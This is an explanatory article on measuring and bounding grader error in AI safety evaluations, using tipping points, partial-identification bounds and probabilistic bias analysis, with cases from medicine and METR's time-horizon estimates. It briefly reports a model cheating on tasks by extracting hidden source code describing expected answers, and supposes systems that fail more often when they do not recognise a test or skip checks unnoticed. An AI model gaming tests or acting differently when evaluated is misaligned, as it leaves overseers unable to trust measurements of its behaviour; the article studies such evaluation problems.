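Neither the Code's margin nor OpenAI's classifications quantify measurement bias. "Cannot rule out" could describe a model just under the threshold, or one well under it that was hard to test. A stated limit on the bias would be easier to check. If a developer said its tests might understate a capability by up to a factor of 2, outsiders could see whether better elicitation later raised the measured capability by more than that.

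## How large would the error have to be to overturn a conclusion?

Evaluators can correct for bias, or allow for it in a guard band, only if they know something about its size. Without a usable calibration sample, they may not know its size or have good reason to think one size more probable than another. They can still calculate how large the grader's errors would have to be to change the conclusion, then judge whether errors of that size are plausible. This is a form of *sensitivity analysis*, which means recomputing a result under different assumptions. The size of error at which the conclusion changes is called the *tipping point*.

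### Finding the tipping point

Suppose a grader flags 40 of 10,000 outputs, so $p$ is 0.4%, and a standard allows a true failure rate of at most 1%. The evaluator concludes that the system is below the limit. If we ignore sampling error for now, a system exactly at the limit would have produced 100 failures. If all 40 flags are real failures, the system reaches the limit only if the grader missed another 60, which is a detection rate of 40%. If the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, about 10 of the flags are false and 30 are real, so the detection rate would have to be as low as 30% for the system to reach the limit.

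The general formula comes from setting the true rate to the limit $t$ in the equation for the observed rate and solving for $d$:

$$d^* = \frac{p - f(1-t)}{t}$$

The conclusion "below the limit" fails if the detection rate is lower than $d^*$.

The tipping points form a straight line when $d$ is plotted against $f$. The line starts at $d$ = 40% when $f$ is zero and falls 9.9 points for each 0.1-point increase in $f$. The conclusion holds above the line and fails below it. The false-alarm rate cannot exceed the observed 0.4% unless the grader flags good outputs more often than bad ones, so the region where the conclusion fails is a narrow triangle. The triangle is tallest at $f = 0$, which makes zero false alarms the worst case for this conclusion, so an evaluator who knows nothing about false alarms can assume there are none.

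To allow for sampling error, the evaluator replaces $p$ with its upper confidence limit. The table uses one-sided 95% limits and keeps the observed rate at 0.4%.

| Outputs | Flags | Upper limit on $p$ | Tipping point if $f$ = 0 | Tipping point if $f$ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.91% | 91% | 81% |
| 10,000 | 40 | 0.52% | 52% | 42% |
| 100,000 | 400 | 0.43% | 43% | 34% |
| No sampling error | | 0.40% | 40% | 30% |

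With 1,000 outputs, the conclusion holds only if the grader detects more than 91% of failures. Adding outputs lowers this threshold, but never below 40%.

For the opposite conclusion, that a system is above the limit, false alarms matter most. The tipping point is then

$$f^* = \frac{p - d\,t}{1-t}$$

The chatbot from the first example has an observed failure rate of 3%. If the judge detects every failure, a false-alarm rate of 2.0% would overturn the conclusion that the chatbot's true failure rate exceeds a 1% limit. If the judge detects only half of the failures, the false-alarm rate would have to be 2.5%.

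### Judging whether the tipping point is plausible

A detection rate below 40% would be poor, but some real graders have had one. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) reports that, in a set of 1,000 expert-labelled responses, GPT-4 detected 79.5% of the toxic ones, GPT-4 Turbo 66.2% and Claude-2 only 34.5%. These are old models, but *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) cites research in which language model judges had true negative rates (detection rates, in the terms used here) below 25%.

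It also matters whether a judge more often accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, roughly 60% to 65% of the three best judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers. Such errors hide failures, so they could overturn the conclusion that a system is below its limit. The figure is a share of the judges' errors, so it does not give the detection rate.

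A high detection rate on familiar failures does not rule out a low overall rate either. Suppose a grader detects 90% of the kinds of failure that its developers tested and none of a kind that they overlooked. Its overall detection rate falls below 40% if the overlooked kind makes up more than about 56% of the failures. The evaluator can then ask, more concretely, whether most of this system's failures could be of a kind that the grader misses. That may be far-fetched for a chatbot that gives short answers, but it is harder to dismiss for an agent that can skip a check without leaving an obvious trace.

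### Bounds from a limit on the errors

Evaluators sometimes know only a grader's overall accuracy, perhaps from its developer's documentation. Suppose that it misgrades at most a share $\delta$ of the outputs. As with an overall agreement rate, the bias is largest when all the errors go in the same direction, so

$$p - \delta \le \theta \le p + \delta$$

A grader that is 98% accurate and flags 0.4% of outputs is compatible with any true failure rate from 0 to 2.4%. At the upper end, 240 of 10,000 outputs are failures, and the grader misses 200 of them while still being right 98% of the time. To show that the true rate is below 1%, the evaluator would need a grader that is more than 99.4% accurate.

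Economists developed bounds like these for survey data. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, showed that an analyst can often bound a quantity that faulty data cannot determine exactly, an approach now called *partial identification*. Their earlier working paper, *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, related the bounds to the "breakdown point" in robust statistics, the share of bad data at which an estimate can become arbitrarily wrong. According to the survey *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), Horowitz and Manski considered both errors that are independent of the true values and errors that may depend on them. A grader's errors are usually of the second kind, because they depend on whether an output is a failure. Molinari (2008) gave bounds for misclassified outcomes under a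 range of assumptions about the amount and type of error.

One of those assumptions, that error rates are limited separately among failures and non-failures, makes a large difference when failures are rare. Manski and Molinari (2008), in *Skip sequencing*, studied a survey of older men, 7.3% of whom said they needed help with bathing. If up to 25% of all answers could be wrong, the true share was between 0 and 32.3%. If at most 25% of the men who needed help and at most 25% of those who did not had answered wrongly, the true share was between 0 and 9.7%, because this rules out the case in which nearly everyone who needed help denied it. For the grader with an observed rate of 0.4%, assuming 98% accuracy on failures and on non-failures separately lowers the upper bound from 2.4% to 0.41%.

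The 25% limit was a judgement. Manski and Molinari knew of no validation study for that survey, so they took guidance from studies of other groups, which suggested error rates of up to 17% and 36%. An evaluator who borrows a limit from another benchmark is making a similar judgement.

Chen and colleagues apply this approach to language model graders. They first prove that verdicts alone cannot identify the failure rate, even if many models grade each output many times. Assuming that failures receive *at least* as many flags as non-failures does not help, because both could still receive the same number.

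A minimum detection rate and a maximum false-alarm rate do help:

$$\frac{p - f_{\max}}{1 - f_{\max}} \le \theta \le \frac{p}{d_{\min}}$$

The lower bound is the failure rate if as many flags as possible are false alarms. The upper bound is the rate if none are and the grader's detection rate is the lowest allowed. For a single grader with yes-or-no verdicts, these assumptions can't narrow the range further. The next table applies several assumptions to an observed rate of 0.4%, again without sampling error.

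| What the evaluator assumes | Possible true failure rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 100% |
| At most 2% of outputs misgraded | 0 to 2.4% |
| At most 2% misgraded, no false alarms | 0.4% to 2.4% |
| At most 2% misgraded, no missed failures | 0 to 0.4% |
| Detection rate at least 60% | 0 to 0.67% |
| Detection rate at least 60%, false-alarm rate at most 0.1% | 0.30% to 0.67% |

Looser assumptions about the direction of error may exclude very little. Chen and colleagues suggest, as an optional check, assuming that the false-alarm rate is at most some multiple of the miss rate. If a single grader flags 0.4% of outputs, a multiple of 1 still allows any true failure rate from 0 to 100%, because a grader that flags failures and non-failures at the same 0.4% rate would satisfy the assumption. The multiple would have to be below about 0.004 to exclude anything. Chen and colleagues recommend labelling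 such assumptions as sensitivity analysis unless independent evidence supports them.

In the toxicity data, experts found 65% of the responses toxic, while GPT-4 flagged 56.2%. Cautious limits on GPT-4's error rates assumed that it caught at least 75.5% of toxic responses and wrongly flagged at most 17.7% of the rest, which put the true rate between 46.8% and 74.4%. The same calculation for Claude-2 gave a range of 10.5% to 90.6%. These limits came from labelled data, but limits from any source can be used in the formula.

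Comparing several graders can also reveal a bad assumption without any labels. If one grader flags 0.4% of outputs and we assume it detects at least 60% of failures, the true failure rate is at most 0.67%. If a second grader flags 3% of the same outputs and we assume its false-alarm rate is at most 1%, the true failure rate is at least 2.0%. These bounds contradict each other, so at least one of the assumed limits is wrong.

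Agreement among judges does not limit how many errors they can make. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found 51 items in a language-reasoning dataset on which all nine judge models were wrong. At least half of the human annotators chose the correct label on 29 of them, so not all 51 were hopelessly ambiguous. An evaluator who set $\delta$ to the share of items on which the judges disagreed would not have counted any of the 51.

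### Testing a comparison

Researchers often check whether their findings are robust by changing some of the judge's verdicts at random. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark covering several countries, did this 1,000 times, using error rates based on how often the judge had disagreed with other labels. The rankings of models hardly changed. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026), which measures AI contributions to collaborative work, introduced random errors at rates of up to 30%. Each of its four main findings held in at least half of the simulated datasets.

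Random changes to verdicts are a mild test because they affect all systems in much the same way. Suppose a judge flags 40 of 1,000 outputs from system A and 60 of 1,000 from system B. Reversing a random 5% of all verdicts would raise the expected failure rates to 8.6% and 10.4%, and A would still look better. But if 20 of B's flags were false alarms and all other verdicts were correct, the two systems would have the same failure rate, even though only 1% of all verdicts were wrong. *XL-SafetyBench* acknowledges that its simulations do not rule out systematic bias.

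Schultzberg gives a bound that covers systematic errors. Let $\beta$ be the largest amount by which the judge's detection rate or its false-alarm rate could differ between the two systems. The differential bias is a weighted average of those two differences, so it cannot be larger than $\beta$ in either direction:

$$\left|(p_B - p_A) - J_A(\theta_B - \theta_A)\right| \le \beta$$

Solving for the true difference gives

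$$\frac{(p_B-p_A)-\beta}{J_A} \le \theta_B-\theta_A \le \frac{(p_B-p_A)+\beta}{J_A}$$

In the sign-reversal example, $J$ is 0.85 and the observed change is a loss of 0.25 points. With $\beta$ set to 3 points, the new version could be anything from 3.8 points worse to 3.2 points better.

This bias can reverse the direction of a true difference only if that difference is smaller than $\beta/J_A$, which is 3.5 points here. Ignoring random error, an observed difference of more than 3 points has the right sign. With 1,000 tasks per version and failure rates around 40%, random error adds about 4.3 points at the 95% level, so the observed difference would have to exceed about 7 points for its sign to be reliable.

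The result is reliable only if the assumed $\beta$ is correct. On the MMLU-Pro biology questions, Mistral Large's false-alarm rates differed by about 24 points between the two models. An evaluator who had assumed a difference of at most 3 points would have accepted the reversed 12.7-point gap as safe. A small labelled sample from each system can limit how large the difference could be, but probably only loosely. With 200 labelled non-failures per system and false-alarm rates of about 5%, the true difference could still be as large as about 4 points even if the samples show none.

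When failures are rare, the difference in false-alarm rates needed to overturn a conclusion is about as large as the observed difference in failure rates. If an update appears to lower a failure rate from 3.0% to 2.1%, a false-alarm rate about 0.9 percentage points lower on the new version would explain the whole improvement.

### What bias-bounded evaluation guarantees

Feuer and colleagues propose a method, *bias-bounded evaluation*, that tests for some biases without human labels. The evaluator starts with a fixed set of outputs and alters one of them in a way that should not affect its score, for example by reformatting it. The judge scores the altered set, and repeating this with other random alterations shows how much its scores typically move. The method then pulls all the scores towards a central value and adds random noise. The aim is to satisfy

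$$\Pr\left(\lVert M(D) - M(D')\rVert > \tau\right) \le \alpha$$

where $D$ is the original set, $D'$ is a randomly altered one, $M$ gives the final scores, and the double bars measure the distance between the two lists of scores. In words, an alteration of the tested kind has a probability of at most $\alpha$ of moving the final scores by more than the tolerance $\tau$.

The guarantee would hold with almost no noise, because the theorem sets only a maximum for it. When a judge is too sensitive to meet the tolerance, pulling the scores together brings it within range. But if all the scores move to a quarter of their original distance from the centre, the real differences between systems also shrink to a quarter. Formatting then has a smaller effect in points but the same effect relative to those differences.

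The researchers tested four judge models on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 difficult chatbot questions. With $\tau$ at 0.5 and $\alpha$ at 1%, the final scores still had a 61% to 99% correlation with the original rankings. (One passage gives the tolerance as 0.05.) A high correlation shows that the method preserved the judge's ranking, which may have been wrong. Shrinking all the scores uniformly would alone leave that ranking unchanged.

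The guarantee covers only the chosen outputs, the tested alterations, and unknown biases whose effects are no larger than those of the tested alterations. Feuer and colleagues warn that people can misinterpret it if the tests miss a larger source of bias. They also make no claim about absolute accuracy. For example, a judge that accepts every skipped laboratory check regardless of how the agent's report is formatted would look perfectly stable.

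Tests of this kind are better at revealing errors than at ruling them out. If reformatting changes a judge's verdict on 3% of outputs without changing whether they are failures, one of the two verdicts on each of those outputs must be wrong. The judge therefore misgrades at least 1.5% of outputs on average across the two formats. An evaluator who had assumed a $\delta$ of 1% would have to raise it. If no verdicts changed, $\delta$ could still be any size.

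### Are such wide bounds any use?

Someone deciding whether to release a system may find these ranges useless. A failure rate between 0 and 2.4% could be well below a 1% limit or more than double it, and a difference between −3.8 and +3.2 points does not show which version is better. An evaluator who reports only a range seems to leave the hard part of the decision to someone else.

The usual reply is that reporting a single number would hide the same uncertainty. Reporting 0.4% as the true failure rate requires assuming that the grader makes no errors or that its errors cancel. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, argues that inference always requires assumptions as well as data. *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* argues in its abstract that estimating bounds is more natural than estimating a single value that the data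 cannot determine.

Honest bounds become useful when the evaluator adds assumptions one at a time and sees which one changes the decision. If the observed failure rate is 0.4% and the limit is 1%, assuming fewer false alarms does not lower the upper bound, but assuming a detection rate above 40% brings it below the limit. The conclusion therefore depends on the detection rate, which is what people who disagree about releasing the system need to argue about.

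Bounds and tipping points can also help evaluators decide what to measure next. Manski and Molinari compared survey designs by adding the cost of each one to the width of the bounds it would leave. In the running example, suppose the evaluator obtains 10 known failures and the grader flags 9 of them. The lower 95% limit on the detection rate is then 61%. Combined with the upper limit of 0.52% on the flag rate from 10,000 outputs, this puts the true failure rate below 0.86%, which is within the standard. (Each of the two limits carries a 5% risk of being wrong.) Grading another 90,000 outputs would only have moved the tipping point from 52% to 43%, without showing whether the grader's detection rate is above or below it. The 10 known failures indicate that it is above, provided that they resemble the failures this system produces.

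## How can several uncertain biases be carried through a whole evaluation?

A tipping point works well for one unknown error rate, but an evaluation usually has several. The grader may miss failures and raise false alarms at rates that nobody has measured well, and the system may behave differently in real use. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use imperfect records to estimate how common a disease is. They handle it with *quantitative bias analysis*, in which they recompute the result under many combinations of assumed errors.

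*Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* (Gerlach-Wood, Tilling and colleagues, 2025) explains that quantitative bias analysis needs a *bias model*, which links the observed data to the truth, and *bias parameters*, the numbers in the model that researchers cannot estimate from the observed data. A grader's detection rate is one example. In a *multidimensional* analysis, researchers try several values of each parameter in every combination. In a *probabilistic* analysis, they give each parameter a probability distribution and draw values from it thousands of times. The values or distributions come from validation studies, earlier research, expert judgement or logical limits.

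Health researchers rarely carry uncertain biases through their analyses. Gerlach-Wood and colleagues cite a review of 565 medical studies in which 44% mentioned measurement error, but only 7% of those (about 3% of the total) investigated or corrected it. They also found 17 software tools for doing so, but these often require specialist knowledge. The calculation for a failure rate, however, is short.

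### Three uncertain biases in one evaluation

Suppose a grader flags 50 of 10,000 outputs, so $p$ is 0.5%, and the limit is 1%. The evaluators think that the detection rate $d$ is 60% or 90% and the false-alarm rate $f$ is 0 or 0.3%. They also suspect that failures are more common in real use than under test, perhaps because the system sometimes recognises a test. Let $a$ be the ratio of the two failure rates, either 1 or 3. The estimated failure rate in real use is then

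$$\hat\theta_{\text{use}} = a\,\frac{p-f}{d-f}$$

where the fraction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The eight combinations give these results:

| Detection rate ($d$) | False-alarm rate ($f$) | Estimate if $a$ = 1 | Estimate if $a$ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.3% | 0.22% | 0.67% |
| 60% | 0.3% | 0.34% | 1.005% |
| 90% | 0 | 0.56% | 1.67% |
| 60% | 0 | 0.83% | 2.50% |

The usual 95% interval for the observed rate runs from about 0.36% to 0.64%, well below the limit. The largest corrected estimate is 11 times the smallest. Three of the corrected estimates exceed 1%, one of them only slightly, and all three have $a$ = 3.

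The estimate changes by a factor of 3 when $a$ changes, about 2.5 when $f$ changes and 1.5 when $d$ changes, so $a$ is the most useful to measure first. If $a$ turned out to be 1, all four remaining estimates would be below the limit and the decision would be clear. Learning only $d$ or only $f$ would leave estimates on both sides of the limit, whatever value we found.

One way to measure $a$ is to run the same grader on outputs from a limited trial with real users. If $a$ is 1, the grader will flag 0.5% again, whatever $d$ and $f$ are. If $a$ is 3, it will flag 1.5% when there are no false alarms and 0.9% when $f$ is 0.3%. Ten thousand outputs would be enough to tell these cases apart without expert labels, but only if the grader has the same error rates on the trial and test outputs.

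The ranking depends on the ranges the evaluators chose. If $f$ could be as high as 0.4%, changing it would move the estimate by a factor of 5, and it would deserve attention before $a$. When $f$ is close to the observed rate, nearly all the flags are false alarms, so a small change in $f$ causes a large proportional change in the estimated number of real failures.

### Combinations and dependence

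Evaluators often test robustness by changing one assumption at a time, but this can miss the combined effect of several changes. The most favourable case in the table gives 0.22%. From there, changing only $a$ gives 0.67%, changing only $f$ gives 0.56% and changing only $d$ gives 0.34%. The system passes in each of these cases, but fails when $a$ and $f$ change together, which gives 1.67%.

Trying every combination avoids this problem, but some combinations may be much less likely than others. A grader that flags more readily catches more failures and raises more false alarms, so $d$ and $f$ may rise together. If they always do, only the first and last rows of the table are possible. The range is still 0.22% to 2.5%, but only one of the four estimates exceeds the limit. However, a grader that understands the task well may have both a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate. If $f$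 always falls as $d$ rises, only the two middle rows are possible. The range shrinks to between 0.34% and 1.67%, but two of the four estimates exceed the limit.

The detection rate can also depend on $a$. If the failures that appear mainly in real use are subtle, the grader may miss more of them, so $a$ = 3 goes with a detection rate of 60%. Both estimates with $a$ = 3 would then be above 1%.

### Drawing the values at random

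The table ignores everything between the two values of each parameter, and it treats the observed rate as exact. A probabilistic analysis addresses both limitations:

1. List the errors in the order in which they arise, and write the equation that undoes them.
2. Choose a distribution for each bias parameter, give the reason for it, and state which parameters rise or fall together.
3. Draw one value for each parameter.
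4. Draw a value for the observed rate, to represent random error. With 50 flags in 10,000 outputs, these values centre on 0.5% with a standard deviation of 0.07 points.
5. Calculate the corrected rate, undoing the most recent error first.
6. If the corrected rate is below 0 or above 100%, record the draw as impossible. Do not change the rate to 0 or 100%.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 many times, for example 50,000. Report the median, the middle 95% of the results, the share above the limit and the share of impossible draws.

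In the example, suppose the evaluators draw $a$ evenly between 1 and 3, $d$ between 60% and 90%, and $f$ between 0 and 0.3%, all independently. The median result is about 0.9%, the middle 95% of results run from about 0.3% to 1.9%, and about 40% of results exceed the limit. Without step 4, the middle 95% would run from about 0.4% to 1.8%. Almost all the uncertainty is therefore systematic, so testing more outputs would hardly reduce it.

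The 40% is not the probability that the system exceeds the limit. Drawing values at random like this is called Monte Carlo simulation, and Gerlach-Wood and colleagues caution that its intervals can't necessarily be read directly as probabilities. A Bayesian analysis also accounts for how well each combination of values fits the data, so its interval can be read that way if the model and the chosen distributions are right.

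The order in step 5 matters because the grader's errors come after the system's behaviour. With $d$ = 90%, $f$ = 0.3% and $a$ = 3, correcting the observed 0.5% for the grader's errors and then multiplying by 3 gives 0.67%. Multiplying first gives 1.34%, because this also triples the false alarms.

Published analyses can go wrong at this step. In *Multiple-bias analysis as a technique to address systematic error*, Gerdts and Ahern (2016) examined a hospital study that attributed 52 of 253 maternal deaths (20.6%) to abortion. They first adjusted for the likelihood that such deaths were missing from the study, which raised the share to about 37%. They then adjusted for misclassified causes of death, which lowered it to about 31%.

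The middle values of the assumed ranges imply that the study recognised about 75% of abortion-related deaths and wrongly attributed about 4% of other deaths to abortion. Undoing those errors should raise the share, but the formula applies the error rates to the 37% as if someone were classifying the deaths again. With the same middle values, correcting first for misclassification and then for missing deaths gives about 41%.

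### A worked case from medicine

Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, used a probabilistic analysis to estimate how many of a health centre's 3,773 patients had chronic hepatitis C. The diagnostic codes in their records correspond to the grader in an AI evaluation. Of the 77 patients with a hepatitis C code, checks confirmed 47, or 1.2% of all patients.

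This count leaves out infected patients whose records had no code. To estimate their number, Goldstein and colleagues used a later group of patients without a code, in which 5 of 341 (about 1.5%) tested positive. About 2.0% of patients had a code, and 61% of those had the disease. Applying the 1.5% rate to the other 98.0% gives an overall prevalence of about 2.7%.

Each run of the simulation drew both percentages from distributions and then simulated whether each patient was infected. Across 1,000 runs, the median was 2.6% and the middle 95% of results ranged from 1.3% to 4.8%. More than half of the estimated infections were therefore in patients without a code, and the evidence for those infections was five positive tests.

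Goldstein and colleagues also report a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 8% for the codes, and suggest that other researchers could use these figures in sensitivity analyses. But even for the same health centre, putting them into the Rogan–Gladen formula with the observed 2.0% gives an impossible disease rate of about −7.5%.

The cause is how the validation sample was put together. It included all 77 patients with a code but only 341 of the health centre's 3,696 patients without one, which made both rates far too high. The estimate of 2.7% implies that the codes detected only about 46% of infections, with a false-alarm rate of 0.8%.

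AI evaluators who label every flagged output but only a few of the others will run into the same problem unless they weight the failure rates among flagged and unflagged outputs by group size, as Goldstein and colleagues' main calculation does.

They also compared patients by race. Non-White patients were 1.73 times as likely as White patients to have a code, but after the bias analysis the ratio was 1.03 (interval 0.59 to 1.86), apparently because the records missed more infections among White patients. Differential error could explain the whole difference. The interval understates the uncertainty, because the researchers had too few cases in each group and enlarged the validation sample a hundredfold for this demonstration.

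### What impossible draws mean

An impossible draw means that the assumed errors do not fit the data, though the reason is not always obvious. Halil, Sitnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, evaluated software that looks for strokes on brain scans. Their trusted label was a final diagnosis that combined radiologists' readings with later scans and clinical findings. By that standard, the software detected 119 of 201 strokes (59.2%) and raised 2 false alarms on the other 1,218 scans.

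The researchers then tested nine combinations in which the diagnoses were also imperfect, catching 95%, 97% or 99% of real strokes and correctly clearing 97%, 99% or 99.9% of the other scans. Six of the nine gave negative numbers of patients. In the other three, the diagnoses caught 99% of strokes, and the software's estimated detection rate was between 59.6% and 72.8%. The researchers also ran a probabilistic version, with the detection rate of the diagnoses centred on 92%. Only 15 of its 50,000 draws avoided negative numbers.

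The negative numbers come from the 121 scans that the software flagged. The diagnoses confirmed a stroke on 119 of them. If the diagnoses missed 5% of strokes, whether or not the software had flagged them, about six of the flagged scans should have had no stroke diagnosis, instead of two. Halil and colleagues conclude that the diagnoses must have caught more than about 98.3% of strokes.

That conclusion is too strong, partly because the calculation leaves out random error. If the diagnoses caught 97% of strokes and the software's flags were all correct, the chance of two or fewer disagreements would still be 29%.

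The calculation also assumes that the diagnoses and the software miss strokes independently, although both may miss the faintest ones. If the diagnoses missed 8% of all strokes and the software missed all of those too, the two would still agree on the flagged scans, so the data would look much the same. But the software's true detection rate would be about 54%, which is lower than the observed rate, whereas under all three feasible combinations it is higher than the observed rate.

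If only a few draws are impossible, evaluators can discard them and report how many there were. If almost all are impossible, they need to reconsider the ranges or the model, because the surviving draws are a small and unusual selection. Halil and colleagues label their 15 surviving draws exploratory and rely on the three feasible combinations instead, but those combinations also assume independent errors.

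Another problem with discarding, Goldstein and colleagues point out, is that it treats all the remaining draws as equally plausible. When they gave more weight to draws that fitted the data better in their comparison by race, the ratio changed only from 1.03 to 1.04. They consider a full Bayesian analysis the better solution.

### Several biases in METR's time horizons

METR defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR obtains it by fitting a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths, so the result depends on the choice of tasks, the human times, the shape of the curve and the rules for counting a success.

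In June, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores such attempts:

| METR counts cheating attempts as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
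|---|---|---|
| Failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Each interval assumes one scoring rule, so even the width of the first does not reflect how much the estimates differ between rules. The 11.3-hour estimate is not a safe lower limit either, because undetected cheating counts as success and makes the horizon too long. Counting detected cheating as failure makes it too short if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. METR instead used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

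A research note from March by METR (2026) goes through several other sources of error. One was a mistake in METR's own method. A penalty term in the curve fitting had made every curve slightly too shallow, and removing it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The note then gives rough sizes for the remaining uncertainties:

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
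| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way, already in the published intervals |
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leaving out public tasks | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, usually 5% to 10% either way for others |
| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower for leading models, with anything from 0 to 60% possible |

The note finds that reasonable choices generally leave the estimates within the published intervals, but the table shows the effect of only one change at a time. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours, and each of the last three changes alone would reduce it to between about 7 and 8.5 hours. If all three applied and their effects multiplied, it would be 3.3 hours, well outside a factor of 2. The effects probably would not multiply exactly, since removing the public tasks also removes some of the long tasks that determine the shape of the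 curve. Estimating the combined effect requires refitting the curve with all the changes made together.

Even the direction of an effect can be hard to guess. METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes. This improved the model's record, but its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and fell to 50% success at a shorter task length.

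### Random errors that create a systematic one

The human times behind these horizons are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of its researchers' estimates for untimed tasks are within a factor of 4. Even if overestimates and underestimates are equally likely, the tasks that appear longest will include many that are shorter than they appear, and a model that completes those gets credit for longer tasks than it actually completed.

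METR estimated the effect with simulation and extrapolation (SIMEX). It added more noise to the human times, recorded how much the time horizon rose, and extrapolated the trend back to zero noise. The 30% in the table comes from this estimate.

Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* why a trend like this can mislead. Statisticians distinguish two kinds of random error in an input. In *classical* error, the recorded times scatter around the true one, as when several people attempt the same task. In *Berkson* error, the true times scatter around the recorded one, as when a researcher assigns a two-hour estimate to many tasks of different lengths.

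Zhao uses METR's data to study whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls during a task. The analysis compares how often one run of a task succeeds with how often two runs both succeed. Under Zhao's assumptions, the resulting number is below 1 only if the risk rises during at least part of the task. In an example with two plausible amounts of noise, classical error inflates this number by 5.8% or 10.9%, while Berkson error leaves it unchanged. Adding noise raises the number with either type of error, so an analyst who extrapolated backwards from that trend would correct for a bias that might not exist.

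Zhao cannot tell from the data how large the errors in the human times are, and so uses the calculation as a sensitivity analysis instead of a correction. The calculation concerns a different quantity from the time horizon, so it does not show that METR's 30% is wrong. However, METR's extrapolation also assumes classical error, an assumption that seems more reasonable for measured times than for researchers' estimates.

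Zhao's results depended heavily on the source of the human times. In METR's newer data, the interval was entirely below 1 for 9 of the 10 leading models. When Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times, this was true for none of them. Using fewer tasks widens the intervals, but the typical estimate across all the models also moved closer to 1, from 0.66 to 0.78.

### Errors drawn at random and errors in one direction

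Another way to carry errors through an evaluation is to add them deliberately. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* used judge models to determine whether people or language models shape the goals of their joint work. Even with random errors added at a rate of 30%, three of the paper's four main findings held in all 300 trials, and the fourth held in 86%. One of the researchers had checked samples of the judge's output and found 92% to 97% of it valid, so the added error rate was much higher than the measured one.

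This is good evidence that random mistakes do not cause the findings, but the judge's real errors may have been less evenly spread. Of nine wrong labels for who had influenced a requirement, six named the wrong party. In the paper's example, the judge credited the user with a requirement that the model had worked out from a vague request. Nine errors are too few to show a consistent bias, but a judge that usually erred this way would understate the models' role.

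The paper's estimates of the models' share of goal-shaping range from 11% to 26%, depending on the kind of task. If 30% of the contributions credited to users really came from the models, the highest share would be 48% instead of 26%, and users would still do slightly more than half of the shaping in that kind of task.

Differences between kinds of task are more sensitive to the judge's errors. If the judge made this mistake for 17% of users' contributions in the kind of task where the models' share was lowest, and never in the kind where it was highest, the true share would be 26% in both. The random test would not reveal this, even at a 30% error rate, because it applies the same error rates to every kind of task. A stricter test would introduce errors in only one direction and in one kind of task at a time.

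### Who chooses the ranges?

Bias analysis replaces one hidden assumption, that the errors are zero, with several visible ones that may also be wrong. In the worked example, about 40% of draws exceed the limit. If the evaluators cap $a$ at 2 instead of 3, only about 16% do. If they keep the range from 1 to 3 but draw $a$ evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 31% do. All these choices are defensible, and a developer who wants to release the system has a reason to prefer capping $a$ at 2.

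Leaving a bias out has an even larger effect. Without $a$, none of the estimates in the first table exceeds 0.83%, and the system passes under every remaining assumption. The range of estimates is also narrower, which makes the analysis look more precise even though it is less complete.

Evaluators can fix the ranges before they see the results, which prevents them from adjusting the assumptions until the system passes. But fixing the ranges early does not make them realistic. Halil and colleagues planned their bias analysis in advance, and almost all of their draws were still impossible. A developer that has tested similar systems may also know beforehand which ranges will produce a favorable result.

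Basing the ranges on validation data is a stronger safeguard, at least for $d$ and $f$, because an outsider can check the ranges against the labels. The validation sample may still be small, as with the five positive hepatitis tests, or selected in a way that distorts the error rates. Labels for test outputs also provide no information about $a$, which mattered most in the example.

If evaluators publish the whole table, readers who disagree with an assumption can look up the result under another one. This works well with eight combinations, but six parameters with three values each would give 729, and most readers would have to rely on a summary.

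A full table also does not reveal a mistake that affects every row. Gerdts and Ahern reported results for 21 sets of assumptions, and the medians that included misclassification were all close to 31%. All of these medians came from the formula that repeats the classification errors instead of undoing them, so their agreement does not show that they are correct.

Evaluators can report how large a bias they have not thought of would have to be to bring the failure rate to the limit. If $a$ is 1, such a bias would have to multiply the failure rate by 4.5 under the most favourable assumptions about the grader, but only by 1.2 under the least favourable ones.
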